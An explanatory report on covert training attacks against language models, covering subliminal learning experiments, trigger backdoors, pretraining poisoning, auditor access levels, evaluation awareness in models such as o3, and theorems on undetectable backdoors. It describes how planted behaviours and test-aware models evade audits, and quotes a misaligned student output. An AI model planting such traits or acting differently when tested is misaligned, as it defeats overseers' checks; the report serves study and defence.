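# How access to a model's weights changes what can be discovered about covert training attacks

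## What covert training attacks are and what each level of access shows

A covert training attack is an attempt to train an unwanted behaviour into an AI model in a way that the attacker expects people checking the data or the model to miss. This report is about attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs resemble the examples in the training data. Anyone who supplies some of those examples therefore has some influence on the model. If the examples look ordinary to a reader, people may not notice that influence until the model misbehaves, and they may still miss it then.

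How much someone can discover about a covert training attack depends on their access to the model. A member of the public can question it through a chat window. A business customer can sometimes fine-tune a provider's model on its own data. The developer has the weights, and anyone can get them once the developer publishes them. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter and who should have which kind of access.

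### The number-sequence experiment

The best-known evidence that harmless-looking data can carry a hidden behaviour comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025), which Nature published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the teacher, to love owls. They did this through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and filtered out every reply that broke a strict numerical format. Finally, they took the original model, without the owl instruction, and fine-tuned it on the remaining numbers to produce the student. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

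*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that a student model trained only on numbers the teacher model had written named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The result was similar when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which largely followed the original procedure, used 10,000 number examples per dataset and tested each student with 50 different questions, 100 times each.

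The comparison student matters because fine-tuning on any numbers at all might shift a model's preferences, though it seems not to. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how far students' internal representations of images moved toward a trait. Five students of a teacher without a trait moved by −0.08% on average, while the students of teachers with a trait moved by 5.44%.

In this literature, a trait is any lasting disposition of a model, such as a preference, a loyalty, or a tendency to give harmful answers. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated in meaning to the trait. Trait-carrying data is training data that gives a model a trait that readers cannot see in the data.

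A more troubling version of the owl experiment used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give malicious or dangerous answers. Such teachers are not hard to produce, because training a model to behave badly at one narrow task can make it behave badly at unrelated ones, as Betley and colleagues showed in a separate Nature paper summarised by Nature Asia (2026). Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to write insecure code. They removed numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, as Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* recounts, but the students still gave more misaligned answers. Students that learned from the misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning also became misaligned, even though the team had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked benign. Students of aligned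 teachers did not. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned than before but did not reach their teachers' rates of misalignment.

The effect depends on shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same or very similar weights, so training pulls both in similar directions. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested another explanation to Scientific American, that some meaningful reference to the trait might have remained in the data after filtering. Co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley mentions a possible example in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. The owl-loving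 teacher often produced the number 121, and plate 121 of Audubon's *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. But if such associations explained most of the effect, students built on a different model should pick up the trait too, and the same numbers did not reliably affect them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that later work has reported some transfer between different models, so the dependence on shared initialisation is a strong tendency rather than an absolute rule.

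Sztyber-Betley herself calls the effect weak, and adds that not every paragraph of AI-written text carries a hidden message. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their claim now seems too strong, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Google model, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that new capabilities, a backdoor and a propensity to hack can also pass from teacher to student, but that success depends on the precise set-up. The effect is therefore real and not limited to preferences for animals, so developers can't safely ignore it,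 even though it fails too often for an attacker to rely on.

### Traits and backdoors, accidents and attacks

The owl preference appears whenever someone asks the right kind of question. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Clarke and colleagues created one by training a student on number lists from a teacher instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, but the student answered in German to up to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name Michael, and to none that mentioned another name or no name. A tester could ask this student thousands of questions without noticing anything odd if none of them mentioned Michael.

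The distinction between a trait and a backdoor is less sharp than their definitions imply, because a trait can depend on context even when nobody planted a trigger. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the system prompt used in training, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without the system prompt, the same student mentioned them in 12.9%. An evaluator who tested without the prompt would have seen a weak preference for wolves, while users of a product that included it would have seen a strong one.

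The effect can be produced deliberately or by accident. Cloud and colleagues discovered it by accident while studying a chatbot that had learned to write flawed code and kept producing 666 and 420 when asked for random numbers. Developers could easily produce it unintentionally too, since they routinely train models on other models' outputs. This practice, called distillation, is cheaper and faster than training from scratch. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail by AI agents and political censorship passed between models through distillation, even after filtering had removed the documents that plainly displayed them.

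Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the owl paper for Nature, thinks both accidents and deliberate misuse are possible. In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, he describes how somebody could deliberately publish useful-looking data written by a model with a hidden goal, but says accidents are likelier than misuse at the largest AI companies. Only the deliberate version counts as an attack in this report. The distinction matters to investigators because, after an accident, the developer usually has accurate records of which model wrote which data, and nobody has chosen the data to defeat a check. After an attack, the records may be false, and the attacker may have known what the checks were.

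### A ladder of access

People in the field usually sort access into three grades, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. White-box access usually means having the weights, and with them all the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the output.

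Three grades of access are too few for covert training attacks. Whether someone has one set of weights or two, for instance, makes a large difference. The following scale has more grades.

| What the person has | What it lets them compute |
|---|---|
| Outputs | How often a behaviour appears across the inputs they think to try |
| Log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text) | How likely a particular reply is, including replies too rare to turn up in a sample |
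| A fine-tuning API (a service that trains the provider's model on a customer's data without handing over the weights) | What a given dataset does to the model's behaviour, by training on it and testing before and after |
| The weights of one model | Activations and gradients for any input, and the effect of altering the model from inside |
| The weights before and after training | The exact change that training made, and how the two models' activations differ on the same input |
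| The training data with its provenance (a record of where the data came from and what was done to it) | Which model or person produced each part, and, with the weights and enough computing power, what the model would be like without that part |

Access to log-probabilities sometimes makes a rare reply far easier to detect than access to outputs alone. If a model gives a certain reply to a prompt with probability *p*, the chance of seeing that reply at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a reply that comes up once in a million times, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone with log-probabilities can score the same reply in one query, but only if they already suspect that reply and have the right prompt.

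With a fine-tuning API, a person can run experiments on training itself. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT students through OpenAI's API, without the weights, so outsiders with fairly modest access discovered subliminal learning in a commercial model. However, they could not see how it came about. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, and Nief and colleagues say this is why they turned to models with public weights to look for an explanation.

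Access to a single model's weights allows many measurements. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) use the weights to estimate how pieces of training data would shift a model's answers, which is not possible through a chat interface. But the weights don't directly show which behaviours a model has learned. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. Steering derived from the trigger worked better than steering derived from general questions, which did no better than random. They point out that a real user would not know the trigger.

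A second set of weights helps because it allows subtraction. Write *W*₀ for a block of weights before training and *W* for the same block afterwards. Then

Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀

is everything that training did to that block. Somebody who has only *W* cannot recover Δ*W*, in the way that nobody can work out last month's spending from today's bank balance. Somebody who has both can break Δ*W* into its component directions and look at the largest. When Nief and colleagues did this with their LoRA students, the single largest direction was enough, in the smaller LoRA set-ups, to reproduce most of the subliminal effect.

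Subtraction shows everything that changed but doesn't mark which part is unwanted. Harabor and colleagues were worried about one such case, models altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts more than 9,000 models labelled as altered in this way, most of them uploaded by individuals. Each was deliberately changed from its original, so finding a difference doesn't show that it has a backdoor.

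The last row of the table covers data and provenance, which are separate from model access because a person can have either without the other. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat training data separately, with three levels of disclosure. At the minimal level, an evaluator learns which topics and sources the developer excluded; at the substantial level, what proportion of the data could serve dangerous uses. Only at the comprehensive level does the evaluator learn how much of the data is synthetic and how the developer generated it. This order makes sense for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which the scheme is meant for. For subliminal learning, however, the most useful fact is which model wrote the data, and an evaluator would learn that only at the comprehensive level.

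A developer can grant any of these levels of access without handing over the model's files. Charnock and colleagues discuss structured access, which means giving people controlled use of a model, in tiers, instead of releasing it. For example, an evaluator might request activations or gradients through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The levels of access describe what a person can compute, not what they can take away.

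### Where an attack can come to light

There are three places to discover a covert training attack: the data, the trained model's internals, and its behaviour.

It would be best to catch a covert training attack in the data, before it affects a model. But Cloud and colleagues could not find the traits in their own datasets, either by eye or with language models. Clarke and colleagues found that the number lists that produced the German-speaking backdoor had no measurable effect when a student was trained on them alone, and took effect only when mixed with other, harmless examples. A batch of data correctly judged harmless on its own can therefore still cause harm in a training run that includes it. However, Rosser and colleagues report that a method they call GradDiff identified the trait in a poisoned dataset without supervision.

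Evidence from models' internals has grown quickly during 2026. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) revealed the implanted behaviour by comparing the model's activations before and after subliminal training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the activations. Adding that direction to a model that had not undergone subliminal training induced the trait, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the effect. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters had planted the traits themselves and knew what they were looking for, so the results don't yet show that these methods can find a trait someone else chose.

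A trait can cause harm only by affecting a model's behaviour, which anyone can observe at any level of access. However, Charnock and colleagues observe that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. Broad questioning will probably reveal a trait like the owl preference, but it probably won't reveal a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

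### Attackers and defenders on different rungs

Debates about access often leave out the attacker and focus only on whether white-box access beats black-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. All of these can vary independently of the defender's access.

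Attackers can target pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of public text. 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, covers a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They tampered with 0.1% of the pretraining text of several models, then trained the models further on clean data. The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had four billion weights. On 92.7% of triggering prompts, at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. The rate for a single attempt would be lower. The backdoor never activated on ordinary requests. This kind of attacker needs no access to the model, only the ability to publish text that a developer will later collect. The developer has, or could have, every level of access, but doesn't know the trigger and has no reason to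 look for a backdoor.

Whether the attacker or the defender has more access varies by case. Somebody who alters a public model and uploads the result has the weights from before and after, has the data, and knows the trigger, while the person who downloads it has the altered weights and, usually, the public original. A customer who attacks through a fine-tuning API knows the data but can observe only outputs, whereas the provider can inspect the data and both sets of weights. If a developer is suspected of building a hidden loyalty into its own model, the suspected attacker has the most access and the outside evaluator has the least. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators often get black-box access and little technical information.

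Giving out weights would greatly help the evaluator who suspects the developer, but it would not help the developer with poisoned pretraining text, who already has them. In the case of the altered public model, publication gave the attacker the original to work from, but it also allows a careful downloader to compare the altered copy with the original.

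## Should auditors get the weights or test through an interface?

An outside auditor who suspects a developer of planting a behaviour in its own model depends on that developer for access. Some researchers think auditors need to work with the weights to do their job properly. Others think developers should keep the weights closed, and that auditors can do most of their testing through an interface. Both camps developed their arguments with many other risks in mind, from biased hiring software to mass-produced disinformation, and covert training attacks are a hard case for both.

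### The case for the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of the argument for white-box audits. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models could only query them and read limited documentation. Casper and colleagues worried that this would become the norm, partly because companies had lobbied for it. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

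They argue that auditors can't query a model with every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which inputs matter, and hunches are a poor way to find a backdoor's trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. And if the product includes a filter that blocks bad answers, an auditor who sees only final outputs can't tell whether the model behaved well or the filter blocked a bad answer.

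An auditor with the weights can search for failures more systematically. Gradients show how a small change to the input would move the model towards an unwanted output, so the auditor can use each attempt to decide where to look next. Casper and colleagues point out that many query-only methods do this search indirectly. They use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients that somebody with the weights could calculate directly. The advantage is clearest for image models. The search is harder for language models because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

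An auditor might provoke a backdoor's behaviour without finding the phrase that triggers it, by altering the model's activations instead of its input text. This could work because the model may represent the triggered state internally in a fairly simple way, even if the phrase is obscure. Casper and colleagues thought this approach especially promising for backdoors and deception, but said it was still an active area of research, and the supporting evidence they cited came from vision models.

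Casper and colleagues best illustrate what internals can add with the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to whoever is talking to it. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor can collect suspicious examples by querying the model, and can also try to train a classifier on its activations to tell which kind of user is present. If no classifier can do it, the model probably has no information to pander with. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Somebody who understood the computation well enough could, in principle, rule the failure out, which is what an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would most like to do. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had managed such a thorough analysis of a large model.

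They also want auditors to be able to fine-tune the model, because further training can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. This matters more for dangerous knowledge than for planted behaviours. For covert training attacks, the most useful part of their proposal may be what they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, internal test results and the training data. Auditors can use the training data to investigate possible poisoning and trace a problem back to its source. They add that an auditor checking whether a developer's fix worked would benefit from the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the fix, which are the same two sets of weights needed for subtraction.

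Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives another reason for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI. The reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour accordingly, which has become a much more pressing concern since 2024. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor restricted to ordinary queries could not have run this experiment, because query access doesn't let anyone edit a model's reasoning partway through.

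Auditors who read only a model's reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness that internal measurements detect. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, internal measurements showed evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Another technique, which turns activations into written explanations, found signs of it 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned it.

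To an auditor, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is much like a model with a backdoor triggered by real use, even if nobody planted one. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That is a sensible precaution when checking whether a model is hiding something, though it seems too strong as a description of every model and test.

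Apollo Research runs evaluations of this kind and would benefit from wider access, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there, so the two sources are not fully independent. But the argument only requires that a model's apparent beliefs about being tested can change its behavior, and the o3 result shows this regardless of anyone's motives.

### The case for an interface

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from a different worry, which is what people will do with a model once they have it. He points out that a model is both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and alter, and the tool does tasks such as writing essays or sorting posts into categories. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

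Shevlane thinks that sharing only some of the information about a model can't limit people to good uses. They will know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute online had full use of the model, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

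Shevlane adds that a developer can't take back information it has shared, and that recipients can pass it on. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can require users to log in, watch for misuse, block the people responsible and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. These controls would also help after a covert training attack. A provider that discovers a backdoor in a hosted model can take the model down for everyone, but a developer that has published the weights can only issue a warning, and copies people have already downloaded will keep working with the backdoor in them.

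One objection is that this gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and require developers to let outside researchers study a model's internals. He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power as widely as people assume, because downloading a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. He compares this to selling handcuffs to everyone, which would still leave arrests to the police.

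Shevlane was writing about users in general, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines what auditors need. It compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Developers can produce very different models from the same data, procedure, or architecture, because the result also depends on their other choices. An auditor who studies only these can raise suspicions but can rarely say how the system will behave. Access to the finished model provides evidence about the system people will actually use.

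Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to also inspecting each component. Queries reveal little about a company's trade secrets. They also don't depend on the model's architecture, so an auditor can repeat a test after the developer rebuilds the system, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Querying takes less money and expertise, and it lets auditors try situations that haven't yet come up in practice.

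Cen and Alur also think AI systems are unusually well suited to this kind of audit. Human recruiters asked to assess sample applications could hide their real preferences from an auditor, but an AI system, they say, is guaranteed to respond in an audit as it would in practice. That assumption was reasonable for hiring software, but the o3 experiment shows that it is no longer safe for large language models. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation of audits as a problem for future work.

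Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum and say auditors should get more where a particular test requires it. They accept that some audits need log-probabilities or more. An auditor also can't learn from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

### Leaks, and tools that may not work

Everybody who has a copy of the weights might lose it, sell it or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues judge that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risks. Even without a copy, someone who can read enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or conceivably the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues agree that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Some internal measurements could reveal a lot more than a small portion of the weights, which probably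 reveals little.

Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections. A developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and return the results, so that the weights never leave. The auditor could develop the tests beforehand, with full access to a mock model and mock data. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. The law can bind AI auditors as it binds financial auditors, with confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a bigger danger than auditors, since rival companies are always trying to hire them.

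This is a good solution for a small number of vetted auditors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, likewise argues that placing evaluators inside a company can combine deeper access with stronger security. The approach is less suited to hundreds of academics who want to look inside a model, because no company will host them all. Remote access could serve more people, but Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make it comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

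The other objection is harder to meet. A developer might hand over everything and the auditor might still find nothing, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. The auditor needs a tool to interpret them, such as a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular property in the activations. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much depends on the quality of that tool. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the harm a model will do in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within *t*, and accepts a probability η of getting it wrong. Then a sufficient number of samples is

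*m* = 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²*t*²),

where γ measures the quality of the probe and equals 1 for a perfect one. With *t* and η both at 0.05, a perfect probe needs about 39,500 samples. If γ is 0.5, the number rises to about 158,000, and if γ is 0.1 it is nearly 4 million. As γ approaches zero, the number grows without limit and access to the internals becomes worthless. Srivastava's calculation is also generous to the white-box auditor in one respect, because it allows samples from real use, which an auditor working before release won't have.

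*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that lie-detection probes with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, where 0.5 is guessing. Auditors looking for covert training attacks should expect unfamiliar kinds, because the attacker chooses what to plant.

This weakens the case for giving auditors the weights but doesn't defeat it. Casper and colleagues call white-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and they argue that outside researchers can hardly improve the tools without it. But they also warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating undeserved trust in a system. Their warning was about black-box audits, but it applies equally to an auditor who has all the weights and uses a probe that doesn't work.

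### Behaviours that no query elicits

Supporters of testing through an interface have to explain what happens when the auditor never asks the right question. Cen and Alur's own mathematics helps to show why this is more serious for some audits than for others. They write a requirement as *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, where *f* is the model and *g* measures how far it breaks the rule. If the rule is that a hiring system must select men and women at similar rates, *g* depends on a difference between two averages, and a decent sample of queries estimates averages well. But a rule can also limit the worst thing a model does on any input in some set *S*:

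*g*(*f*) = max over *x* in *S* of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η,

where ℓ is the harm done by the model's answer to *x* and η is now the most harm the rule allows. A rule against backdoors is of this second type. The worst answer in a sample shows that the maximum is at least that bad, but it doesn't show how much worse the model might be on inputs that nobody tried.

Srivastava shows that an auditor may gain nothing by using each answer to choose the next question instead of sampling at random. He considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a scattered set of triggers, which any given query has a probability ε of hitting. Ordinary answers contain no hint about where the triggers are, so an auditor who asks *m* questions has at most an *m*ε chance of finding one, however the questions are chosen. If triggers make up one in a billion inputs, an auditor who asks a million questions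 has at most a 0.1% chance. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, he also proves that a model could respond to a secret in a way that no tester with realistic computing power could distinguish from safe behaviour without knowing the secret.

These are worst cases. Real backdoors may also activate on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, or slightly change the model's other answers, which would give a patient auditor clues. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that query-based audits missed a hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a system adapts to testing, even exhaustive tests in one setting may fail to distinguish an aligned model from one that only looks aligned there.

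Cen and Alur partly answer this by noting that the law can decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If an audit presumes that a model complies until the auditor proves otherwise, the developer has reason to disclose as little as possible. If it presumes that the model does not comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. For backdoors, the second rule would push developers to give auditors more access voluntarily, because queries alone could never show that a model has no backdoor. But the rule might be impossible to satisfy if white-box tools can't show this either. Regulators would then have to accept a lower standard of proof or keep every model off the market.

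### Weights for auditors, an interface for the public

Shevlane argues against giving a model to everyone, while Casper and colleagues want deep access for a few auditors working under safeguards. Because the two positions are mostly about different people, a developer could satisfy both by offering the public an interface and letting auditors work with the internals.

In 2022, Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Alternatively, trusted researchers could have deeper access through the interface than ordinary users. Casper and colleagues describe much the same arrangement, which they call de facto white-box access. Apollo Research asks for activations, fine-tuning, the model's unedited reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards, and expects that sensitive work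 could be done in isolated environments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats query access as the minimum, with deeper access for high-stakes questions. Companies have started to move toward deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for the nonprofit METR, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six of its staff inside OpenAI.

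People still disagree mostly about whether auditors should have to justify getting more access or companies should have to justify giving less. Cen and Alur start with queries and add whatever access a particular test requires, partly because broad access carries risks and partly because auditors can't tailor a procedure to every system. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. Cen's more recent work with Goyal and Ho suggests that neither starting point is right for every audit, since access to internals added little when they measured fairness but a great deal when they looked for manipulation. Apollo's default seems better for covert training attacks, which attackers design to survive ordinary testing.

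Remote access, where the developer runs the auditor's analysis, best protects the developer's secrets, but it relies on the developer's honesty. If an outsider has poisoned the training data, the developer is a victim and has good reason to run the analysis honestly. If the auditor suspects the developer, which is when an independent audit matters most, remote access is weakest because the developer could run the analysis on a clean copy and send back reassuring results. Auditors on the premises are harder to fool because they can check for themselves which weights the company is serving to customers.

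Somebody also has to decide who counts as an auditor. Nief and colleagues needed models with public weights to study how subliminal learning works. If every developer kept its weights closed, researchers like them would need permission, and companies might not give it to people whose findings could embarrass them. Shevlane thinks better interfaces could recover some of the advantages of open models, and proposes a central body that would host models for many developers and decide who may do what with them. This would help small laboratories that can't afford to build secure interfaces, and could take decisions about access away from the companies whose models researchers want to examine.

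## The view that no inspection of a finished model is enough

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights, while Cen and Alur think queries are often enough. Both positions assume that a finished model contains evidence that the right access would reveal. But some cryptographers have proved that an attacker can put a backdoor in certain kinds of model that no practical test will reveal, even to an auditor who has every weight. If the same holds for large language models, no amount of access to a finished model can show that it has no backdoor. Developers would then have to rely on provenance and secure training, which means controlling what goes into a model and who can interfere while it trains.

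### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The key works like a trigger phrase, except that it can be used to alter any input so that it sets off the backdoor.

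To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with a backdoored one. An auditor receives a model from one of the two and has to say which. Let *M* be an honest model, *M*′ a backdoored one, and *T* the auditor's test, which outputs 1 when it flags a model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*, the difference

Pr(*T*(*M*′) = 1) − Pr(*T*(*M*) = 1)

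is negligible in size. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model, which excludes trying every possible input. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power as the problem grows. So an auditor who flags 30% of the backdoored models will also flag almost exactly 30% of the honest ones, and might as well choose at random.

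A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The stronger property, white-box undetectability, means that no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with access to the complete model, including its weights.

### What the first theorems prove

The black-box theorem covers every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, somebody without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original behave differently. Finding one would require the ability to forge digital signatures, the codes that prove a message came from the holder of a secret key.

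Having the weights would not help the auditor find such an input, but the auditor might see from them that something was wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking part of the model from anyone reading the weights. Their black-box theorem is therefore an argument against relying on queries, and is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors the weights.

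The white-box theorem is a problem for both camps, but it covers far fewer models. Its main version applies to networks with one hidden layer that use random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. Even an auditor who has the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the tampering.

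The proof shows that an efficient test for the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The tampered numbers look like ordinary random numbers but contain a faint regular pattern in a secret direction. Telling the two apart is known as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The encryption intended to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard. The honest and backdoored models differ only in their random numbers, so someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could train a model with them and run the test on it to learn whether the batch contained the pattern. An efficient test can therefore exist only if the lattice problems are easier than cryptographers think.

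A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a very common kind of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the variables. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the random-feature backdoor can be built with ordinary scientific software, and that their statistical tests found no difference from clean models.

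### Later theorems and the networks they cover

The white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern language models, and later work has extended it in two directions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method and networks of any depth, as long as the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The theorem assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs that do the same thing impossible to tell apart efficiently. The extension to language models also needs a way of hiding messages in ordinary text.

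Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and obfuscation of this strength is still far too slow for practical use. Their theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated one, so a cautious buyer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) obtain a stronger kind of undetectability without using obfuscation. Their theorem covers deep feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from one layer to the next, under three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and must compress its input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of a digital image.

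Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether one of these networks has a backdoor. If the first layer turns *n* input numbers into *m*, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it approaches zero as the compression gets stronger. The attacker exploits pairs of very different inputs that produce almost identical outputs, and honest networks of this kind have such pairs too. An auditor who found one therefore still couldn't tell whether the developer was honest. The attacker has planted a way to make these pairs, which nobody else can find efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumptions only to show that other people can't exploit the backdoor.

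They also point out a weakness in the earlier random-feature backdoor. Somebody without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage and its undetectability is of little use.

None of these theorems covers a large language model that a developer has trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Ordinary training adjusts the first layer along with all the others, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. The theorems do show that the full weights aren't always enough to detect a backdoor, so anyone who claims they are enough for language models has to explain what makes language models different.

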